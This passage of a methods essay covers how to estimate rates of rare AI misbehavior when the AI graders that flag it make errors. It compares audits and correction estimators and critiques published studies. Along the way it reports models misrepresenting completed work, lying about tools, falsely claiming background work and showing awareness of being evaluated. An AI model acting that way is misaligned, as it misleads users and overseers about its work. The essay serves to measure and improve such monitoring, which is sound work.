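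If experts check only the flagged conversations, they learn the first term but not u. Since u cannot be negative, 0.08% is a lower bound on the share of all the conversations that contain misbehavior, as long as the experts don't confirm any false flags. The true share could be much higher even if u is small, because there are 9,892 unflagged conversations. If one in 1,000 of them contained misbehavior, there would be about ten hidden cases, more than the eight found among the flagged conversations, and if one in 100 did, there would be about 99.

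Reading a few hundred unflagged conversations is not enough to rule out many missed cases. By the rule of three, finding no misbehavior in 300 of them is compatible with a u of up to 1%. If u were 0.08%, there would be eight hidden cases, as many as were found. To show with 95% confidence that u is below that level, experts would need to read about 3,700 unflagged conversations and find no misbehavior.

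Unless experts check every flagged conversation, the ones they check must also be chosen at random. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) used simple markers to find users mistreating chatbots, then compared an AI judge's verdicts with those of people who labeled the same items blind. Based on the human labels, precision was 16.4% (interval 8.9% to 28.3%) for one category of words and 88.9% for apologies. But people checked only the first rows of each file. In one file, five of the sample's seven true positives were in the first 22 rows, which is unlikely to be chance, so precision in those rows overstates precision in the whole sample.

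### Deciding which conversations to check

Experts can check some kinds of conversation at a higher rate than others. The estimate stays unbiased if the evaluator sets each conversation's chance of selection in advance, makes every chance greater than zero, and weights each checked conversation by one divided by its chance. The allocation rule that Ameur and colleagues use makes the chance of selection proportional to √[q(1 − q)], capped at 100%, where q is the probability that a conversation of that kind contains the misbehavior. The evaluator can estimate q from a random pilot sample.

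In the running example, q is 7.4% for flagged conversations and 0.02% for the others, so a flagged conversation should be about 18 times as likely to be selected. With 1,050 labels, the same number as in the calibration sample, the best plan is to read all 108 flagged conversations and 942 of the unflagged ones. The standard error is then about 0.054 percentage points, roughly an eighth of that for the Rogan–Gladen estimate.

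A single case can greatly change the estimate from such an audit. About four times out of five, the 942 conversations will include neither of the two missed cases, and the estimate will be 0.08%. If they include one, it will count as 10.5 conversations and raise the estimate to about 0.19%. A clean conversation that the experts mistake for misbehavior gets the same weight, so another expert should reread any case found among the 942.

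Evaluators often watch the results as labels come in and stop when the interval looks decisive. Ordinary intervals do not account for this. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits of up to 3,000 tasks each and recalculated a 95% interval after every task. The interval contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the audits. A *confidence sequence*, a wider kind of interval designed for repeated checks, did so in 99.5%.

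### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) is a more general method that combines predictions for a large group with trusted labels for a smaller subset (*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, 2026). Here the predictions are the reviewers' verdicts, which are easier to collect than the trusted labels from experts.

Suppose experts label m conversations drawn at random from the traffic, and the reviewers judge those m as well as n others. Write θ_L for the share of the labeled conversations that contain misbehavior, p_L for the share of them that reviewers flag, and p for the share that reviewers flag among the n others. The PPI estimate is

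θ_PPI = p − (p_L − θ_L)

The bracket is the reviewers' net overcount in the labeled sample. Subtracting it removes the bias without separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity.

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the experts' own count and uses the reviewers only to adjust it:

θ_PPI++ = θ_L + λ(p − p_L)

With λ = 1 this is PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the reviewers. The value that minimizes the variance is

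λ = n/(n + m) × (precision − u)

If flags are only weakly correlated with misbehavior, precision is close to the miss rate u, and λ is close to zero.

For example, suppose experts label 1,000 random conversations and find one real case. The reviewers had flagged that case and 12 clean conversations. Among 10,000 other conversations, the reviewers flag 108. Then θ_L is 0.1%, p_L is 1.3% and p is 1.08%. PPI gives 1.08% − 1.2%, or −0.12%, and so does the Rogan–Gladen formula. In the labeled sample, precision is 1/13 and u is zero, so λ is 10/11 × 1/13, or 0.07. PPI++ gives 0.1% − 0.07 × 0.22%, which is about 0.085%.

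The *efficient influence function* is a tool from statistical theory that gives the smallest variance that well-behaved estimators can achieve in large samples. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* uses it to construct an estimator for AI judges. Write μ(v) for the probability that a conversation with verdict v contains misbehavior, so that μ is the precision for a flag and u for a pass. The estimator is

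θ_EIF = average of μ(v) over all n + m conversations + average of [truth − μ(v)] over the m labeled ones

When verdicts are yes or no and μ comes from the labeled sample, the second average is zero, which leaves the audit identity with estimated values. In the example, reviewers flagged 121 of all 11,000 conversations, or 1.1%, and 1.1% × 1/13 is again 0.085%. In large samples, PPI++ with the best λ matches the efficient estimator when verdicts are yes or no, but it can be less precise when the judge gives scores.

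Neither method can extract much information from a reviewer whose flags are mostly wrong. In large samples, the variance of both is

[θ(1 − θ)/m] × [1 − ρ²·n/(n + m)], where ρ² = J²·θ(1 − θ) / [p(1 − p)]

Here ρ² is the squared correlation between the reviewers' verdicts and the truth, which is 0.06 in the running example. With 1,050 random expert labels, the reviewers' 10,000 verdicts reduce the variance by only 5%, as much as 59 more expert labels would. Perfect sensitivity would raise ρ² to just 0.09, but a specificity of 99.9% would raise it to 0.36. The two-flag rule would raise it to 0.55 if errors were independent, and the verdicts would then reduce the variance about as much as another 1,050 expert labels.

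The table compares the methods when the true rate is 0.1%, each with 10,000 reviewed conversations and 1,050 expert labels:

| Method | What the experts label | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 50 positives and 1,000 negatives | 0.42 |
| PPI | 1,050 random conversations | 0.33 |
| Experts' count alone | 1,050 random conversations | 0.098 |
| PPI++ or the efficient estimator | 1,050 random conversations | 0.095 |
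| Weighted audit | All 108 flagged conversations and 942 unflagged ones | 0.054 |

Two of the methods that use the reviewers' verdicts do worse than a method that ignores them. The weighted audit does best because it uses the verdicts to choose which cases the experts check.

### Labels for one model or for many

Rogan–Gladen has the advantage that its calibration sample can come from outside the traffic being measured. The sample must contain verified positives and negatives, in any proportion, on which reviewers make errors at the same rates as on the traffic. PPI++ and the efficient estimator require a sample of the traffic itself, drawn at random or with known selection probabilities. Because a new AI model produces new traffic, these two methods need new expert labels for each model.

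Fiedler shows that this requirement also applies to PPI++. Suppose an evaluator labels conversations from model C and wants the rate for model A. The PPI++ estimate is θ_C + λ(p_A − p_C). If the reviewers' error rates are the same for both models, p_A − p_C equals J(θ_A − θ_C), so the estimate is right only if λ is 1/J. With that value, the formula becomes the Rogan–Gladen estimate, which is unstable when J is small.

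Reusing error rates can save labels when there are many models to compare. In the running example, Rogan–Gladen would need about 17,600 verified negatives and unlimited traffic to match the 0.095 points that PPI++ achieves with 1,050 labels per model. Sharing those negatives would save labels once there were about 17 models, provided the error rates were the same for all of them.

Experiments by Ameur and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction can be far off when a judge's error rates differ between agents. They cite an analysis of AI judges that decide whether web-browsing agents completed their tasks. The judges recognized 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of the agents' records but only 18% to 48% in the longest. An agent that takes many steps would therefore look worse than it is. In a partly simulated benchmark of four agents, the correction was off by as much as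 24.5 percentage points when it used the same error rates for every agent. Its 95% intervals contained the true success rate 1.6% of the time, and it never ranked the four agents correctly in 250 attempts. Estimates based on random expert audits of each agent had a bias below 0.3 percentage points, and their intervals contained the true rate about 94% to 95% of the time.

PPI++ also did better than shared error rates in Fiedler's comparison of Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, but its estimates were not always accurate. On mathematics questions, Gemma was ahead by 0.3 points, but PPI++ with the same total number of labels estimated that it was behind by 0.9, with an interval from −8.4 to 5.9. On biology questions, with Mistral Large as the judge, PPI++ correctly estimated that Gemma was ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8, and the interval from 5.9 to 23.7 excluded the true difference. When the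 judge is weak, PPI++ relies mostly on the labeled questions, so nearly all of the error from an unlucky sample of those questions remains in the estimate.

### The January 2026 comparison

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, from January 2026, compared these estimators in simulations of 2,000 items each. True rates ranged from 10% to 90%, and sensitivity and specificity were each 60%, 70% or 80%. Experts labeled a random 1%, 5% or 10% of the items (about 20, 100 or 200). The researchers ran each combination 1,000 times and calculated 90% intervals.

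The intervals from all the corrected estimators contained the true value about as often as intended, or more often. PPI++ and the efficient estimator had the narrowest intervals, typically 35% to 55% narrower than those of PPI. When sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++ and the efficient estimator. With 20 labels, Rogan–Gladen was also noticeably biased, because a sample that small may contain only about three positives from which to estimate sensitivity.

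A proof accompanying the simulations shows that PPI has a smaller large-sample variance than Rogan–Gladen at every true rate if the judge is better than chance but imperfect and the labeled items are a random draw from the data. The main reason to choose Rogan–Gladen is that a large calibration sample can serve many models, and the proof does not cover that case.

The researchers then used real votes from Chatbot Arena, where people had compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models. Two AI judges assessed the same pairs of answers, and a random tenth of the 414 to 494 votes per pair of models served as labels. Over 1,000 random splits, the average 90% intervals for Claude's win rate had these widths:

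| Estimator | Width (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| PPI++, the efficient estimator and maximum likelihood | 27 to 30 |
| PPI | 35 to 44 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 76 to 96 |

The comparison leaves out the simplest alternative, which is to count the 41 to 49 labeled votes and ignore the judges. By the standard formula, that would give intervals about 23 to 26 points wide, so the judges' verdicts probably did not help on these data.

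### Bounding the judge's error rates

In April 2026, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* proposed another approach for evaluators with few expert labels, constrained maximum likelihood. Ordinary maximum likelihood finds the true rate, sensitivity and false-positive rate that make all the observed counts most probable. It is as precise as PPI++ when there are enough random labels, but can produce implausible error rates when there are few. The constrained version allows only error rates within set limits.

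The method sets these limits from the labeled sample. Starting from uniform priors, it calculates a 75% credible interval for sensitivity and another for the false-positive rate, then searches only within those intervals. For the sample of 1,000 labels in the PPI example, the false-positive rate would have to lie between about 0.9% and 1.7%. Sensitivity, estimated from a single real case, could be anywhere from 35% to 94%. The range for the false-positive rate spans about 0.8 percentage points, eight times the true misbehavior rate of 0.1%, so the limits do little to narrow the estimate of that rate.

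The method brought modest gains at higher rates. The researchers estimated how often a small model misclassified toxic comments and how often the model Alpaca-7B gave unsafe answers. Compared with PPI++ and similar methods, the constraints reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or a 5% smaller typical error. A version that groups items by the judge's confidence and estimates error rates separately for each group reduced the mean squared error by up to 23% for the comments and just over 30% for the unsafe answers. The gains were largest with the fewest labels.

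With more labels, the constraints can become a disadvantage. The paper's theory covers the simplest case, in which the evaluator fixes the error rates at assumed values. This reduces the variance but introduces a bias if the values are wrong. More labels reduce every method's variance but not this bias, so unconstrained methods eventually become more accurate.

When the behavior is rare, nearly all of that bias comes from the false-positive rate. For the running example with 1,050 random labels, the paper's formulas imply that assuming a fixed false-positive rate beats PPI++ only if the assumed rate is within about 0.12 percentage points of the true one. An estimate from 1,000 verified negatives is typically off by 0.31 points. Even assuming exactly the right rate would reduce the standard error only from 0.095 to 0.078 points.

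### Tests at low true rates

None of these experiments tested a true rate near 0.1%. The lowest rate in the January 2026 comparison was 10%. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) used three AI judges to help estimate the share of misinformation in a set of headlines, but the true share was 55%. The paper's method needed 616 human labels for an interval ten percentage points wide, compared with 742 for the next best method. An interval that wide would be useless for a behavior that occurs in one conversation in 1,000.

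*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* tested true rates as low as 1%, where its method performed badly. With 100 expert labels, 10,000 judge verdicts, and a judge with 99% sensitivity and specificity, the constrained estimates averaged 1.8%. Their mean squared error was 0.006, which corresponds to a typical error of nearly eight percentage points. The share of positives among the 100 expert labels alone would have had a typical error of one point. A few runs with estimates close to 100% would be enough to explain the difference. At a true rate of 2%, the same method had a typical error of only 1.2 points, slightly better than using the expert labels alone. The paper warns that the data may barely determine the answer when the labeled sample contains few positives. At a true rate of 1%, more than a third of samples of 100 contain none.

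At a rate of 0.1%, nine out of ten such samples would contain no real case. For those samples, PPI++ and the efficient estimator would both give an estimate of 0% with a standard error of zero, although by the rule of three the true rate could be as high as 3%.

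## Reviewer error in published rates of AI misbehavior

AI developers publish misbehavior rates at or below the 0.1% in the running example, usually without correcting them for reviewer error. Readers can rarely make the correction themselves, because few reports give the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity. But a published rate puts an upper limit on how often the reviewer flagged clean conversations, and readers can use it to calculate how accurate the reviewer must have been for most of the flags to be right.

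### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Williams and colleagues wanted to forecast how often an OpenAI model would misbehave after its release. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. AI graders then labeled the replies. After the release, the same graders labeled real traffic, which for GPT-5.4 came from about 700,000 conversations.

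In that traffic, the graders flagged 259 of every 100,000 turns for misrepresenting completed work, meaning that the model claimed to have finished a task or answered a question when it had not. They flagged 207 for lying about tools and 8.3 for claiming to be working in the background. Williams and colleagues describe these rates as the outputs of fixed procedures that they have validated but that may be imperfect. They reused graders that OpenAI had validated for its system cards, and they give no sensitivity or specificity for any of the 20. (The GPT-5 card's figures for its deception monitor are not enough to correct that monitor's rates either.)

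For claims of background work, the grader's false-positive rate cannot be above 0.0083%. A rate of 1% would alone produce about 1,000 flags per 100,000 turns, far more than the grader actually raised. The grader's false-positive rate is therefore much lower than that of the reviewers in the running example, but the behavior is also much rarer. If the grader wrongly flagged just 0.004% of clean turns, a specificity of about 99.996%, half of its flags would still be false.

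The table gives that break-even specificity for five kinds of behavior. The last column uses the rule of three to show how many clean turns a grader must review without flagging any before an evaluator can be 95% confident that most of the grader's flags are right.

| Behavior | Flags per 100,000 turns | Specificity at which half the flags are false | Clean turns needed, with no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
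| Misrepresenting completed work | 259.1 | 99.87% | 2,300 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 99.90% | 2,900 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 99.97% | 9,500 |
| Claiming background work | 8.3 | 99.996% | 72,000 |
| Showing awareness of being evaluated | 2.2 | 99.999% | 270,000 |

Rereading the flagged turns would take much less work. A rate of 8.3 per 100,000 comes to at most 58 flags in 700,000 conversations, so experts could check every one. There would be about 1,800 flags for misrepresenting completed work, and rereading a random 200 of them would be enough to estimate precision to within about seven percentage points. OpenAI could publish the resulting counts without releasing any conversations.

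### Forecasts and changes between models

Williams and colleagues tested their method by comparing its forecasts with the rates in production. Across 60 combinations of model and behavior, the two correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is good evidence that the simulation predicts what the graders will flag, but little evidence that the flags are right, because the same graders produced both sets of rates. If every flag were false and each grader had its own constant false-positive rate, the forecasts would still match production almost perfectly.

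A constant false-positive rate cannot explain a change between models, however. The grader for lying about tools flagged 65 of every 100,000 turns by GPT-5.2 and 206.8 by GPT-5.4. If its false-positive rate was the same for both models, that rate was at most 65 per 100,000. Apart from sampling error, at least 142 of the 207 flags against GPT-5.4 (69%) were therefore correct, and the true rate at least tripled. The bound would fail if GPT-5.4 used tools more often in honest ways that the grader mistook for lying. For misrepresenting completed work, the flagged rate rose only from 256 to 259, so the same reasoning shows only that at least about 3 of the 259 flags were correct.

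Missed cases matter more for the study's search for new kinds of misbehavior. Williams and colleagues searched the GPT-5.4 conversations for kinds that nobody had listed in advance and found none. They took this as support for their prediction that no new kind would occur at a rate of about 0.003% or more. This conclusion rests on the assumption that the search detects any kind of misbehavior that appears at least ten times in the sample. A behavior with a true rate of 0.003% would appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, and almost certainly at least ten times.

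But if the search detected only half of the occurrences and still needed ten to identify a pattern, the lowest rate it could rule out would double to about 0.006%. If it detected one in five, that rate would be 0.014%. The evidence for its sensitivity comes from a single behavior that Williams and colleagues already knew about. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. They found that the method would have caught this before release, but they call the evidence limited because the behavior was fairly common.

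Outside researchers who copy the method usually can't see a model's chain of thought. Sheahan and Carroll graded replies to public WildChat prompts both with and without showing the grader this reasoning. On average, the WildChat rates for misaligned behavior differed from the production rates by a factor of 3.6 when the grader saw the reasoning and 4.0 when it did not. For concealing uncertainty, hiding the reasoning roughly tripled the error. Even if OpenAI published its graders' error rates, outsiders who can't see the reasoning could not use them for a behavior like that.

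Sheahan and Carroll also point out that one flag in their 100,000 conversations corresponds to a rate of 0.001%. At that rate, a single mistaken flag would account for the whole estimate.

### Anthropic's disempowerment study

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) measured how often conversations with Claude could undermine the user's judgment, using 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common severe problem was "reality distortion potential", in which the assistant confirms delusional beliefs or supplies fabricated information. A classifier found it in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140. Two other severe problems, in which users hand over moral judgments or personal decisions to the assistant, were rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000.

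When Anthropic announced the results, one commenter suspected that false positives alone might exceed such a low rate. The commenter argued that a person reading harmless conversations would probably misread more than one in 1,000 as deeply manipulative. If the classifier does better than chance, its false-positive rate can't be higher than the flagged rate, but it could be almost as high, and then nearly all of the 1,140 flags would be false.

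The study's validation can't settle the matter. Sharma and colleagues had a person rate 50 conversations on seven scales, three for types of disempowerment and four for related factors such as the user's vulnerability. Each scale had four levels: none, mild, moderate and severe. Claude Opus 4.5, the model that did the main classification, matched the person's rating exactly in 74% of the 350 cases and was within one level in 96%.

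Fifty conversations are too few to measure a false-positive rate this low. If all 50 had been clean and the classifier had rated none of them severe, its false-positive rate could still have been as high as 6%, almost 80 times the published rate. Showing that most of the severe ratings were right would require testing the classifier on about 7,900 random clean conversations and finding that it rated none of them severe.

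The agreement figures also don't show the most important error, which is rating a moderate case as severe. This counts as agreement within one level, but it is a false positive for the severe rate. Suppose 1% of conversations were moderate and the classifier rated 4% of those as severe. These false positives alone would produce a severe rate of 0.04%, more than half of what the study reports. The commenter raised a similar concern, expecting many borderline moderate cases for every severe one. A count of the conversations that the classifier rated severe but the person did not would have been more informative than either percentage.

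Sharma and colleagues took the 50 conversations from English-language conversations on which users had given feedback, not from ordinary traffic, and deliberately included extra ones that the classifier had rated severe. Feedback conversations seem quite different from ordinary traffic. A screening model, which filters out conversations with little relevance to disempowerment, kept about 22% of a feedback sample but only 7% of the ordinary traffic.

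That screening step makes the severe rate more credible and reduces the number of conversations experts would need to check it. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened the conversations and passed 110,233 to Opus. As under the two-flag rule, a clean conversation could become a false positive only if Haiku passed it on and Opus rated it severe. The 1,140 severe ratings are about 1% of the conversations passed to Opus. For half of them to be false, Opus would have had to wrongly rate about 0.5% of the screened conversations as severe. To rule that out, experts would need about 580 clean conversations that had passed the screener, with none rated severe by Opus. That is less than a tenth of the 7,900 needed without the screener. Sharma and colleagues note that screening may reduce false positives but did not test whether it does.

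The screener also discarded about 12% of the conversations in the feedback sample that the full classifier rated moderate or severe for at least one type of disempowerment. If it discarded the same share of severe cases in the main sample, correcting for this would raise the rate only from 0.076% to about 0.086%.

### An argument from few detections

Sharma and colleagues used separate classifiers to look for signs that a user had been affected, such as regret over a message the assistant had drafted. The classifiers found actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and actual action distortion in 0.018%. The researchers had only a handful of positive examples, so they adjusted the prompts until the classifiers' output matched their own judgment on those examples.

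They argue that this still gives reasonable assurance of a low false-positive rate, because a classifier prone to false positives would have produced many spurious detections in the larger dataset. This argument restates the cap on the false-positive rate, and it correctly shows that the rate is low in absolute terms. But a published rate of 0.048% is reliable only if the false-positive rate is low compared with 0.048%, and a small number of detections can't establish that.

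The study describes its figures for actual disempowerment as likely lower bounds, since people who regret following the assistant's advice may never return to say so. This reasoning accounts for missed cases but not false detections. For example, if the classifier found half of the cases of actual reality distortion, but more than half of its detections were false, the true rate would be below the published 0.048%.

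Differences between topics are easier to defend. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe for some type of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those on software development. If the false-positive rate was the same for both topics, it was below 1%, so at least seven of the eight percentage points were true positives. However, clean conversations about relationships probably look more like disempowerment than clean conversations about code do, so their false-positive rate may well be higher.

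### Pinterest's content measurements

Pinterest has used AI labelers for more than a year to estimate each day what share of views goes to posts that break its rules. According to Dobi and colleagues, the company normally publishes the uncorrected rate on its internal dashboards and monitors the labelers' sensitivity and false-positive rate separately. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the estimated false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate.

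At that threshold, roughly one flag in ten is false, so the measured rate is at most about 11% too high. If the labeler catches 90% of real cases, the missed cases offset the false flags almost exactly. Below the threshold, the correction would remove little bias and add noise from the estimated error rates. The reviewers in the running example have a false-positive rate of 1%, which is 93% of the observed rate and far above the threshold.

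The rule is harder to apply when violations are rare. If the measured rate is 0.1%, the threshold is a false-positive rate of 0.01%. A labeler would have to review 30,000 clean posts without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that the labeler's false-positive rate is below that threshold. Dobi and colleagues recognize this problem and choose the size of their validation samples based on how many negatives they need.

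Pinterest also turns on the correction when the gap between the AI labels and human labels approaches the smallest change the dashboard should detect. In the paper's examples, that change is 5% to 6.5% of the average rate. At a rate of 0.1%, a rise of 0.005 percentage points in the false-positive rate would look like a 5% increase in violations.

For this reason, Pinterest treats a sudden increase as suspect until someone checks it. Staff rerun the labeler on the same posts and send the flagged posts that most affect the estimate to policy specialists. If the specialists confirm that the labeler is at fault, staff remeasure its error rates, apply the correction and revise the figures for the affected days. Most of the false positives are borderline posts rather than harmless ones, but Pinterest still counts them as errors because its metric is supposed to follow the written policy.

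Pinterest launches a new metric only if the labeler's results are close enough to specialists' labels on a test set and to the majority vote of three human reviewers. After launch, human reviewers check a random subsample of each day's posts, drawn with the same selection probabilities as the main sample. Pinterest also repeats the test with refreshed sets, partly because switching AI models can sharply change the error rates. In one policy area, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 18 percentage points more of the violations than Claude Opus 4.6 did.

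The random subsample is essential because error rates measured on the test sets would give a badly wrong correction. Dobi and colleagues report error rates only relative to those of a single trained human reviewer. In the same policy area, a majority vote of three AI labels had a false-positive rate 2.7 percentage points below that reviewer's. A false-positive rate can't be negative, so the human must have wrongly flagged at least 2.7% of the clean test posts. Gemini's rate was 3.3 points above the human's, so it wrongly flagged at least 6%. If rates like these applied to ordinary posts, false positives would far outnumber real cases of any rare violation, so the test set presumably contains many more hard cases than ordinary traffic does.

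Pinterest keeps its actual violation rates confidential, along with its labelers' absolute error rates for each policy, so only its staff can correct the figures for labeler error.

### AuAu's corrected rates

*AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) reports both corrected rates and the error rates used to correct them. The benchmark measures how often 17 language models express authoritarian attitudes, such as unquestioning support for those in power. In one part, the models respond freely to statements from psychological questionnaires. In another, they answer 1,000 realistic requests for writing on political topics.

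A questionnaire response counted as authoritarian only if all three AI judges agreed that it was. On 200 responses with human labels, weighted to match the full set, this panel had a sensitivity of 38% and a false-positive rate of 3%. J is therefore 0.35, and the correction multiplies any error in the observed rate by almost three. GigaChat, a Russian model, has a corrected rate of 79%, which implies that the judges flagged about 31% of its responses. The 95% interval for the corrected rate runs from 52% to 100%. A panel sensitivity of 31% instead of 38% would be enough to raise the corrected rate to 100%.

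Requiring all three judges to agree was probably the wrong choice for this part of the benchmark. Individually, the judges had false-positive rates of 7% to 12%, but each caught more of the real cases than the three did under the unanimity rule, so their J values were between 0.40 and 0.49. Corrected rates on the questionnaires ranged from about 15% to 79%, and at rates that high, a larger J usually matters more than a lower false-positive rate. Requiring unanimity would make more sense for a rare behavior.

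The realistic requests come closer to that case, with corrected rates from about 1% to 7.7%. Einwiller and colleagues trained a judge on 80% of 296 labeled responses and used the rest to measure its errors. They report a sensitivity of 0.58 and a false-positive rate of 0.00.

Two decimal places are not enough here, because a reported false-positive rate of 0.00 could be anything below 0.5%. A corrected rate of 1% means the judge flagged about 0.58% of responses, so false positives hidden by rounding could account for most of the flags. If the false-positive rate were 0.4%, the corrected rate would be 0.3% instead of 1%. The highest corrected rate would fall only from 7.7% to about 7.1%.

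The labeled sample can't determine the false-positive rate to more decimal places. Einwiller and colleagues deliberately included many responses that another AI model, Kimi K2, had classified as authoritarian, then gave these less weight when calculating the error rates. Before weighting, judges trained in the same way wrongly flagged an average of 18% of the clean responses. The near-zero weighted figure therefore depends mainly on the responses that Kimi K2 had not classified as authoritarian. The whole labeled set contained 80 of these, so the part kept for testing had only about 16. A judge that flags none of 16 clean responses could still have a false-positive rate of 17%.

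The low flag rates on the 1,000 requests are better evidence that the judge makes few false positives, provided its errors are similar across models. In that case, its false-positive rate is at most around 0.6%, which still leaves the lowest corrected rates very uncertain.

### Other reports from 2026

Some reports use a high specificity to argue that their rates are lower bounds. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) found state-aligned answers in 10.91% of trials and advises reading this as "at least 10.91%". A human check of 200 trials found three false positives from one AI judge and one from another, but many more missed cases from both. If the false-positive rate is 1.5% (three in 200), the true rate is at least 10.91% as long as the judge's sensitivity is below about 88%. But three false positives in 200 are also compatible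 with a false-positive rate of 4.3%, in which case sensitivity would have to be below about 65%.

The same paper argues that the judge's errors barely affect odds ratios between groups, since the unknown sensitivity cancels out of the ratio. This holds only if false positives are negligible in the group with the lower rate. Suppose the true rates in two groups are 20% and 2%, which gives an odds ratio of 12. With a sensitivity of 60% and no false positives, the observed ratio would be 11. With the same sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 1.5%, it would be 5.5.

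Other studies check whether different judges give similar results. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) reports that 12.58% of 2,583 emails between AI agents were misaligned, with an interval from 8.9% to 16.6%. Two judges from other model families ranked the agents' underlying models in much the same order. But all three judges found fewer cases than human labelers did, so the true rate is probably higher than 12.58%. At least one judge flagged 16.57% of the emails, which is at the top of the interval. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for the judges' errors.

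Sheahan and Carroll likewise replaced their judge with one based on OpenAI's o3 and found almost the same ranking of 15 models. Two judges that both flag too much, or both flag too little, can agree on a ranking and still give the wrong rates.

Ravikumar reports errors in both directions for the judge of invented recommendations, which made 24 mistakes on the labeled titles, eight of one kind and 16 of the other. The net error was only four percentage points, but reporting it alone would have been misleading, because the two kinds of mistake offset each other to that extent only for that mix of real and invented titles. The correction was usable for Amazon's catalogs, where invented items were common and the corrected rates ran from 44% to 65%, although it had failed for films. Ravikumar also discloses that the labeling form showed the judge's verdict, which may have biased the human labels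 toward it and made the judge look more accurate.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* publishes the counts behind both error rates, so a reader can repeat its correction and calculate an uncertainty interval. *Catching One in Five*, by contrast, has no measured specificity.

### What a report should publish

To repeat a Rogan–Gladen correction, readers need the counts behind the observed rate, the specificity and the sensitivity, which are in the first three rows of the table. Readers can use the last two rows to estimate the true rate without using the reviewer's error rates.

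| Counts to publish | Running example | What readers can calculate |
|---|---|---|
| Units flagged, out of all units reviewed | 108 of 10,000 | The observed rate and the cap on the false-positive rate |
| Verified negatives flagged, out of all verified negatives | 10 of 1,000 | Specificity and its uncertainty |
| Verified positives flagged, out of all verified positives | 40 of 50 | Sensitivity and its uncertainty |
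| Flagged units that experts confirmed, out of those they reread | 8 of 108 | Precision and a lower bound on the true rate |
| Unflagged units in which experts found misbehavior, out of those they read | 0 of 942 | An upper limit on missed cases |

Counts are better than percentages because they show the sample size. A specificity of 99% could mean 99 of 100 or 9,900 of 10,000, and the first is almost useless for a rare behavior. The observed count should be the one before any correction or clipping. If the evaluator weighted the sample, readers also need the weights, or at least the counts for each group sampled at its own rate.

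A report should also define the unit it counts and explain where the calibration sample came from, including whether the verified negatives were drawn at random from the traffic. It should state which version of the reviewer produced the labels, what instructions it had, and whether it saw the model's chain of thought. It should also state who assigned the reference labels, whether those people could see the reviewer's verdicts, and how often two of them disagreed, both on clean cases and on cases of real misbehavior.

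A report that ranks several models should give the calibration counts for each model separately, or say that it assumes reviewers' error rates are the same for all of them. If many conversations come from the same users, it should also give the number of users.

For a rare behavior, the most useful addition to a published rate is usually how many flagged cases experts reread and how many they confirmed.
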